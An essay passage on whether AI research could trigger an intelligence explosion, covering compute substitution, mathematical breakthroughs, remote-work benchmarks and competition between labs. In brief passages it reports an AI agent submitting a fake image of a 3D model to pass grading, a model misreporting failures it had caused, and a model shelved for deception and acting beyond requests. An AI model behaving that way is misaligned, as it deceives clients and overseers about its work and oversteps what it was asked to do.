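The earlier rule that automating nine-tenths of the work allows at most a tenfold speed-up assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. With the σ of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses for research tasks, the ceiling at 90 percent automation is about 370-fold. People in this model concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, and extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the limited work on the others. At 50 percent automation, the ceiling is twofold under the earlier rule and about sixfold with Tadepalli's σ. These ceilings assume unlimited AI labour,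 so real speed-ups would be smaller.

The gap between 10 and 370 depends on a number that nobody has estimated for AI research, as Tadepalli acknowledges. He took his value of 0.61 from a model of automation in the whole economy. Some research tasks probably have no substitute. For example, if a company chooses the wrong research direction, a thousand extra experiments in that direction won't help much.

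The evidence on whether AI can take over such choices is mixed. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. But Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The agents in the shadow evaluations also gave up on research directions far too early, although they ran on older models.

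Agents may also run out of ideas faster than people do. METR tested this on NanoGPT, a public challenge to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent of extra speed. An agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. This was a single run by one agent, so it is weak evidence about newer models. If the pattern is general, a company can't get much further just by running the same agents for longer, and millions of artificial researchers would achieve far less than one would expect from their number.

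*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that uneven abilities like these would produce growth in spurts. Suppose a training process requires two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that step's compute to zero, the whole process is only twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other step. Some steps also have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

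AI can get around this limit by learning the remaining tasks before they slow everything down. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson, Halperin and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can cause an explosion even though some tasks still need people. Tadepalli's estimate of high capability returns suggests that automation is moving fast enough, but it is based on tests with clear goals and automatic scoring, which the tasks most likely to remain for people lack.

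### Experiments and company data

AI companies already have numbers that would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. The most valuable is again how much compute it takes to train and run a model at a fixed level of ability. Public data on training compute have been poor since 2024. If companies reported these figures for both small and large models, outsiders could tell how much progress would continue without larger training runs.

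Companies could also report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. Outsiders have almost no data on the cost of agents, the share that is changing fastest. These figures would replace the one-third that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. They would also help show whether labour should have the one-third weight that pushes Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. Companies would understandably hesitate to show rivals such figures, which is a reason to prefer Chan and colleagues' proposal for standard reports to governments and outside auditors.

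Measuring how well research labour can substitute for computing power requires an experiment, because past budgets can't separate the effect of cheaper chips from everything else that changed. A company could randomly give some research teams more computing power and others more labour, then compare how much each team improved its software. Human labour would make this expensive, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests using AI labour instead. The cheapest option it lists is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

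A survey asking managers about doubling labour would probably fail, however. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if σ is 2. No manager's guess is accurate enough to tell these apart, even though only the higher value allows an explosion. With a hundred times the labour, research would increase 2-fold if σ is 0.5 and 30-fold if σ is 2. An experiment with AI agents could test increases of that size, since a company can run a hundred times as many agents on one project for a few weeks without hiring anyone.

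Ho and Whitfill propose two further kinds of experiment. One would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would show whether the simple or the frontier version of substitutability is closer to the truth. The other would measure how much past software progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. If most of it came from data, they would think an explosion less likely, though AI could also help produce the data. Only a few companies can afford the largest version of the first experiment, but smaller laboratories could repeat it at several sizes and look for a trend.

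One reader of their article doubted that such experiments would teach much beyond what ordinary machine learning research already covers. The reader preferred to study the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as how well AI learns from few examples and whether it can keep learning while it works. Those studies would help assess the capability condition, for which the evidence is weakest on long, loosely defined projects. They wouldn't show how fast AI is getting cheaper to run or how many experiments it needs, and these are the points where an explosion currently looks most likely to fail.

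## Whether better AI research yields general and superhuman ability

An intelligence explosion at an AI company would first produce systems that are extremely good at AI research, but they might not be as good at medicine, management or politics. I. J. Good avoided this problem by defining his machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Anyone who thinks, like Yudkowsky, that a narrower machine could start the process has to explain how the other abilities would follow.

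### Why the ability might spread

AI researchers mostly work on methods of learning, and a better method helps with whatever a model is learning. A company that makes training twice as efficient can produce a model that is better at law and chemistry as well as programming, because the model learns all of them in the same training run. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, for example, and developers now use it for images, speech and protein structure too.

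Some skills will lag because the training data contain little practice at them, but automated researchers could supply that practice. To teach bookkeeping, for example, an agent could write accounts for thousands of imaginary companies, hide errors in them and reward a model for finding the errors. The agent would have a record of each error, so no person would have to mark the answers. Liu and colleagues describe two early systems of this kind. Absolute Zero generates reasoning tasks and checks the answers by running code, while R-Zero trains one model to set problems and another to solve them. A company with millions of automated researchers could build training tasks for hundreds of occupations at once.

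AI research includes planning, weighing evidence, dividing up work and explaining results, so a system that could do all of it would already have many of the skills of a good manager or scientist. This reasoning holds only if AI research is fully automated, since agents that merely improve results on well-defined measures don't need most of those skills.

Current models are often strong in more than one field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on an index of mathematical ability and scored 164 on one for software, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. But computers can check most answers in both fields, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

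### Feedback outside code and mathematics

The main argument against transfer is that AI learns fastest from cheap, quick and accurate feedback, which most human work doesn't offer. Developers train a model to write code by testing many attempts and rewarding the ones that work. Suppose a skill takes a million attempts to learn. If each test takes a minute and the developer runs 1,000 at once, the tests take about 17 hours. If each test is instead a three-month experiment on animals, a million tests take 250 years, even with 1,000 running at once.

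Noisy results slow learning further. A single computer-checked proof can establish a theorem. But if one sales pitch works 50 percent of the time and another 55 percent, a company needs roughly 1,600 trials of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A large company can make that many sales calls, but no political party contests 1,600 comparable elections. Developers could train the model on simulated elections, but it would also learn the simulation's errors.

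Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be on the favourable side of this divide, since agents can quickly test whether a change speeds up their own progress. They think advances in biology might have to rely on slower, noisier or costlier feedback from the real world.

People also learn management and politics from poor feedback, and some become very good at them. Poor feedback therefore may not prevent AI from reaching human level in these fields, but it is a reason to doubt that AI would pass that level as quickly as it has in mathematics.

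### Mathematics in 2026

AI has improved very quickly at mathematics, where computers can check a proof exactly. In mid-2025, the best models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In May 2026, OpenAI disproved a geometry conjecture from 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. By that summer, an AI model had also resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when polynomial functions can be reversed, open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026).

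On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of these results solve the whole problem and another 27 percent solve special cases. The model therefore completely solved about 6 percent of the problems it received. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 21 percent of the results are counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

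Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on November 20. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a known estimate. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had confirmed the proof.

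djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025, and their record for a single year was four. On this evidence, AI is far better than any person at finding proofs for problems that people have already stated.

Some of the solutions also show a kind of transfer, though only within mathematics, by applying ideas far from where they originated. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, which uses an object from one branch of mathematics to study shapes in another. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as different as could be.

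Choosing which problems to work on is much harder to automate. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate endless open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but that most of them would teach us nothing. A proof-checker can confirm an answer but can't show whether the question was worth asking. People also did some of the creative work on the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting with an easier setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

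People may also struggle to use what AI discovers. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas. So a superhuman ability to prove theorems doesn't immediately make AI better at engineering or medicine.

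### Paid work on a computer

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of broad ability. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by freelancers on the website Upwork. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how it works. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

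The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Better models account for only part of the rise. In the July tests, the leading model could spend up to $150 on each project, while the others could spend $50. Those tests also used new software that added a second agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and returned it with a list of faults.

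The 41.3 percent score is for projects that begin with written instructions and end with a set of files. Many jobs consist instead of meetings, long-running responsibilities and unwritten requests, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of remote jobs. A project passes if the work is professionally acceptable, so even a perfect score would not show that AI was superhuman.

Still, the rise is probably the best evidence that progress extends beyond code and mathematics, because no automatic test can tell whether a client would like an animation or a building design. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from better general learning and how much from direct practice at such work. An intelligence explosion could produce general ability through either one, provided that automated researchers could keep using it.

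The Center for AI Safety also found a serious obstacle to training on this kind of work automatically. When it tried replacing the human graders with AI, the AI graders overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the model. Training with the AI graders would have rewarded the fake. Grading may improve along with the agents, since grading and doing the work both require using professional software and noticing faults. The agent that inspected work in July was already useful, though AI was not yet reliable enough to set the scores.

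Other tests show a similar weakness in judgement. Epoch AI tried models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two met 65 percent of the criteria for a human employee. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then treated these failures as an important finding about the models. By October, however, AI could make basic charts well enough for Epoch to hand over part of that job. A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reported that none of six models met the employee standard overall.

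In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a wider range of tasks and judged it close to human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. When he asked it to recreate a famously difficult 1941 literature course, it researched 35 major works and built a website about them. The first version was accurate but joyless. Fable fixed each problem he raised within minutes, but it had not found any of them itself. These were one professor's informal tests, though the results agree with Epoch's finding that judgement lags behind execution.

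Much of the economy has hardly any tests for AI models. In Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, 208 of 923 US occupations have at least one task with five or more benchmark questions. These include 29 of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor supplies human experts to AI developers, so it benefits if people worry about such gaps. But developers will find it hard to train a model in a skill they can't measure.

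### When human examples run out

Developers have trained language models mainly on internet text and on demonstrations by people, and both sources have limits. Chan and colleagues report that new internet data will probably be too scarce after 2028 to sustain even the present pace of AI improvement. Demonstrations can't take a model far beyond human ability, because people can only demonstrate skills they have.

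Synthetic data, which AI models produce, can fill part of the gap. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the developer then trains it on the attempts that reached the right answer. The check adds new information by separating good reasoning from bad. Without a reliable check, training may reinforce the model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues note that models asked to correct themselves without outside evidence sometimes make their answers worse.

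The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. One common training method compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all fail. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 16 attempts produce at least one success only 15 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent if the chance is 10 percent. A weak model therefore can't learn much by attempting the Riemann hypothesis repeatedly. It needs a long series of problems, each a little harder than the last, and automated researchers could write such a series in any field where they can check the answers.

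The shortage of human data is therefore a serious problem mainly in fields without good ways to check work. Customer feedback could help there, since a client who rejects a design supplies an example that no earlier text contained. It is an imperfect replacement, because clients may approve work that looks good and fails later.

### Whether human level is a stopping point

There is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the level of skilled people. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on about 20 watts and learn everything in one lifetime. A data centre has none of these limits. A system only as skilled as a good engineer could still get more done by working ten times as fast, without sleep, in thousands of copies. In mathematics, AI went from the standard of outstanding school students to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months, with no visible pause at the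 level of the best mathematicians.

Copies can also share what they learn, which partly makes up for poor feedback in fields like medicine. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day treats about 200,000 in a forty-year career. An AI system that advised on 200,000 patients a day could gather a career's worth of cases in one day. It would still wait as long as the doctor to find out whether a treatment worked, but after a year it would know the early results for millions of people.

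The best reason to expect a pause at human level is that models learn so much from human work. A model that perfectly imitated one expert would be no better than that expert, but models learn from many people, whose mistakes partly cancel out. If 11 experts each have a 70 percent chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right 92 percent of the time. A model that learned to give the majority's answer would be right more often than any one of them. Following the majority doesn't fix errors that all the experts share, which only new evidence can correct.

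New evidence may require slow experiments, such as growing cells, that more thinking can't speed up. Chollet's view that intelligence depends on its surroundings is most convincing here. But a better scientist needs fewer experiments. If people would need 20 one-month experiments in sequence to solve a problem and an AI system needs 5, the AI system finishes in 5 months instead of 20. Slow experiments therefore limit how fast AI can improve on human knowledge, but they don't prevent it from exceeding human ability. I expect the same to be true of business and politics, with the important difference that the right answer there keeps changing as other people adapt.

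### Three different outcomes

AI is already superhuman in a few fields, including Go and theorem proving. AI research could be next, since it has many clear measures of success. If so, AI might keep improving itself while still needing people to run a company or judge a design. Chan and colleagues point out that a long gap between narrow and general superhuman ability would give society more time to adapt.

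Superhuman ability in all digital work is a much higher standard, and it would satisfy most definitions of superintelligence. AI has not reached it, since the best agent fails more than half the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Faster AI research would probably close much of this gap, because many failures come from not checking files or not noticing faults, and developers can build training tasks for both skills. It is less clear how they would train a model to set a ten-year strategy better than any person, because nobody can grade the strategy for ten years.

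Acting on the physical world would take longer still. Chan and colleagues think even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because it would have to wait for experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulators. It might not have to wait for better robots, since it could direct people and use existing factories and laboratories.

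## What the record shows about rivalry and the pace of AI

If AI research can produce superhuman systems, competition between companies might determine whether it does so this decade or much later. In theory, rivalry could speed up progress, but it could also waste effort. The question is hard to settle from history because nobody can observe how the same field would have progressed without rivals.

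Causation also runs both ways, because investors fund new companies when AI improves. A period of fast progress will therefore have many rivals even if rivalry contributes nothing. In the same years, chips were also getting cheaper and researchers were learning that larger models work better. The best available evidence of rivalry's effect comes from cases where a company changed its plans because of a rival.

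### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google could have released a chatbot well before OpenAI did. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017, described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Apart from a limited trial of LaMDA in 2022, the company kept both from the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, eighteen months after the LaMDA demonstration. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Google's managers had told staff they were moving more cautiously than a small start-up because the company's reputation was at risk. The New York Times reported before the end of the year that the managers had declared a "code red". Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

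Anthropic also held back a model. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers in 2023, when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

In these cases, rivalry ended a delay, but only in releasing models that already existed. Researchers at both companies could keep working on better models in the meantime. An earlier release speeds up research only indirectly, for example by bringing in money or showing how people use the model.

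Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported almost no increase in capital spending in the first full year after ChatGPT's release, from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023. Spending then rose to $52.5 billion in 2024 and about $91 billion in 2025. Rivalry is only one possible reason for the rise. ChatGPT also showed that a huge number of people wanted a chatbot, and Google would probably have spent more once it knew that, even without competitors. But without them it might have taken years to find out, because it was reluctant to release a chatbot.

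Releases have also become more frequent. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4 fourteen months later. The next three versions of Opus arrived two to four months apart. Part of this change is packaging, because a company can release one large improvement or several small ones.

Some companies have also spent less time on testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, whereas one person who tested GPT-4 had been given six months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. Cutting testing from six months to a week brings the next model forward by nearly six months if the company waits for the tests to finish before starting work on it. Otherwise, the cut changes only the release date of the model being tested.

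### Two companies with the same proof

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic solved the same two famous problems, in both cases at almost the same time. The first was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially more time as it gets larger. OpenAI released a refutation on October 26, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16.

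The second problem was whether VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. According to a blog post by Scott Aaronson, both companies proved on November 23 that they differ, and Anthropic published first.

An extra research group speeds up a result only by the additional time the other groups would have needed to reach it. In these two cases, that was very little. Anthropic would have had the core 3-SAT algorithm ten days before OpenAI published even if OpenAI had never worked on the problem. Without Anthropic's work on VP and VNP, that result would apparently have been delayed only until later the same day.

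Such close finishes would be very unlikely if the companies had been searching independently, as in the simplest patent-race models. Suppose each has a constant daily chance of success and an average wait of one year. After one succeeds, the other has only a 2.7 percent chance of following within ten days. The chance of this happening for both problems is about 1 in 1,400. More likely, both companies' models became good enough around the same time, and the companies tried them on the same well-known problems. Publication dates may also be closer than discovery dates, because a company with a nearly finished proof has a strong reason to publish when its rival does.

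The two pairs are a biased sample, since people notice coincidences. OpenAI's 372 results from early October show that it can also find many results on its own. And we can't tell from a close finish how fast either company would have gone without the other. They may have finished close together because each was trying to keep up with the other, in which case both would have been slower alone. If rivalry led both companies to use their best models on these problems months earlier, it saved that time, even though either company could have dropped out near the end without much loss.

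### How quickly followers catch up

Theorems are unusually easy to duplicate because everyone can read the problem. A new way to train models is harder to copy, but competitors still catch up quickly. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, four months later. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the frontier by about three months.

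Without the American companies, the world would probably have lost more than seven months, because followers learn from leaders which methods work and sometimes use the leaders' models directly. The gaps don't show how much followers speed up leaders, which depends on whether leaders also use followers' advances.

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions, often with the reasoning written out, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't have to discover how to get such answers itself. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, to give much smaller models some of R1's ability to reason.

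Officials and people in the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped China. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that an unnamed US official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several reasons.

Chips seem to matter at least as much to one of these developers. On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, including centres outside China. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these chips completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. Moonshot could still distill American models under the rule, so if its expectation is right,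 distillation can't make up for the lost chips.

Distillation mostly helps followers. A model that learns only from a stronger model's answers will usually remain weaker, so copying narrows the gap without improving the best models. Followers can still speed up the leaders by publishing new methods, as DeepSeek did with R1, or by frightening them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to R1 by writing on X that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence that a leader reacted to a follower, but it again concerns release dates.

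### A shelved model and a call to slow down

Companies can still hold a model back despite competition. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back.

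The decision delayed OpenAI slightly in a close race. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited at most two months past the original date. The cancelled release isn't evidence that research slowed down, since a company can learn from a model it never sells.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought that even an extra year or two, spent on making AI follow its developers' intentions, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

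- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Rival developers quickly agreed in principle to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), Altman too promised to admit outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Agreeing on a speed is harder, partly because American companies may need an antitrust waiver to coordinate.

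Meanwhile Anthropic was speeding up, and Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that same month. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but its data end in October, too early to show whether the call to slow down had any later effect.

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay with a more specific promise, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on improving later models' capabilities. Anthropic presents this as an experiment and a first small step, but Häggström considers it absurdly inadequate.

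The effect would indeed be small, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the two weeks. If the new model would make them 20 percent more productive, they would lose between two and three days of progress by waiting 14 days. Häggström supposes for illustration that six more generations would follow once self-improvement takes off. The waits would total 84 days, but the lost progress would be about two weeks, compared with the year or two that Amodei said would be valuable. The rule would delay progress more if each new model were a much better researcher than the last.

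### What leaders say about their rivals

People in the industry often say competition keeps them from slowing down alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that employees of frontier developers signed in July 2026, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Joe Benton, who had just left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were "trapped in a race" and that if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place.

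Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the reasoning behind such fears as a prisoner's dilemma, though they reject that reasoning. Two countries each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. The events of September fit this model fairly well, since companies that want everyone to slow down have made only small sacrifices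 on their own.

But the same events could also have happened if the companies simply wanted to go fast. A company that would have moved fast anyway can use a rival as an excuse, and it risks little by calling for a general slowdown if nobody expects one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his first essay. Amodei may be entirely sincere, but we can't tell from his words how fast Anthropic would go if OpenAI disappeared.

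American leaders may also be overestimating China's effort to build superintelligence. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American companies may be speeding up because of a race that their main foreign rival has not fully joined. Rivalry would still be the cause, but correcting the belief about China might weaken that rivalry.

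### A race in the laboratory

An experiment can show how people respond to a rival without relying on what they say about their motives. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

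Unsafe choices also exposed the winner, or both players if they tied, to the risk of a setback that wiped out all earnings from the game. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and half that for a player who had chosen it half the time.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but people did not. A separate test of willingness to take risks didn't predict people's choices either. People chose Unsafe more often when the maximum was only 10 percent, but the researchers added that group later.

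The difference between 60 and 90 percent may have mattered so little because any lead takes the whole prize, which makes even one Unsafe choice very tempting. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds carries a risk of only 10 percent, so the player can expect about 99 units.

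A later search through 2,888 decisions by 338 people found that the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. For someone who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. However, the estimate falls to 1.3 in a model that accounts for each pair's general tendency to take risks, and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

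The evidence is even weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives people to take risks. Being ahead significantly reduced Unsafe choices in only one of the two full models, and only when both players had just chosen Safe. In a simpler model, people who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though that result was not significant at the usual level either.

Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been slower or safer alone. Players didn't invent anything, and the rules fixed how much speed an Unsafe choice added. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people match a rival's risks, but none about how much sooner a real technology would arrive.

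### Faster and worse protein structures

The best evidence on competition in real research comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures of quality. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used this archive to test whether scientists rush when they fear someone else will publish first.

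They first estimated how important each structure would have looked before anyone started work on it. They used facts that researchers already knew, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations the structure would receive. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Teams were 4 percentage points more likely to race each other for the more promising structures, an increase of 60 percent. Scientists finished these structures more than two months faster, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Most teams on promising projects had no direct rival, so if competition caused the whole difference in quality, the fear of a race must have been enough to make people hurry.

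Hill and Stein's results hardly changed when they adjusted for difficulty, in case important proteins are harder to work on. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which the US government pays to deposit many different structures. These groups care much less about publishing first. Only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in journals, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's. Studying them is about as close as anyone has come to observing the same field with less rivalry, and the quality of their structures fell less steeply with importance.

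Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with researchers from several sciences. Those who read that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Hill and Stein chose at random who read this, so the difficulty of the project can't explain the difference. However, the experiment measured what researchers expected to do, not what they did.

Competition produced first versions of structures sooner, but at lower quality. Later teams eventually made up most of the difference, usually by running a new experiment, which costs about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

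Scientists rushed even though second place was worth a great deal. In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. AI companies might therefore rush too, even if they could still earn plenty of money by finishing second.

The comparison with AI is limited because solving a protein structure is a fairly standard project with a clear end, and competition mostly changed how long scientists spent on it. A company can't finish a frontier model two months early just by checking less, because the training run would still take as long. The study also measures the speed of individual projects, so it can't show whether the field as a whole learned faster, since money spent on redoing old structures could have paid for new ones.

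### How to isolate the effect of rivalry

The simplest improvement to the laboratory race would be to let some people play alone. They would face the same choice between speed and risk, and earn a prize for reaching a target. Researchers could then compare them with players who had one rival or several.

To learn how real companies respond to competition, researchers need the companies' plans as well as their release dates. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful test because it was based on OpenAI's own safety results, not on anything Anthropic did. If Anthropic then lengthened its testing or moved chips back from research to customers, that would suggest it had been hurrying out of fear of OpenAI. If it changed nothing, the fear probably mattered less than people say. The outside evaluators now working inside both companies could look for such changes in schedules and budgets,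 if the companies let them publish what they find.

The new chip rule offers a similar test for rivalry between countries. It weakens Chinese developers for political reasons, without directly changing what American companies can build. If American companies are hurrying because of the race with China, they should slow down somewhat as Chinese models fall further behind.

None of these tests would show whether many groups do better than one with the same total resources. AI agents make that experiment much cheaper. A laboratory could give one team of agents a fixed amount of computing power and ask it to speed up a small training run as much as possible. It could then divide the same amount among four teams that can't see one another's work, and again among four that share every result. Repeating this a few dozen times would show how much splitting the resources and sharing the results each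 change the pace. The experiment would be only a small model of the industry, but it would compare one group with several while holding total resources equal, which can't be done with the historical record.

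## What forecasters predict and how their forecasts have fared

Nobody has run experiments like these on whole companies, so people can only forecast when AI will take over AI research. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, some simulate the research process, and others rely on the judgement of people who follow the field. Forecasts made in 2026 ranged from 2027 to well into the 2030s.

### Extending the time horizon

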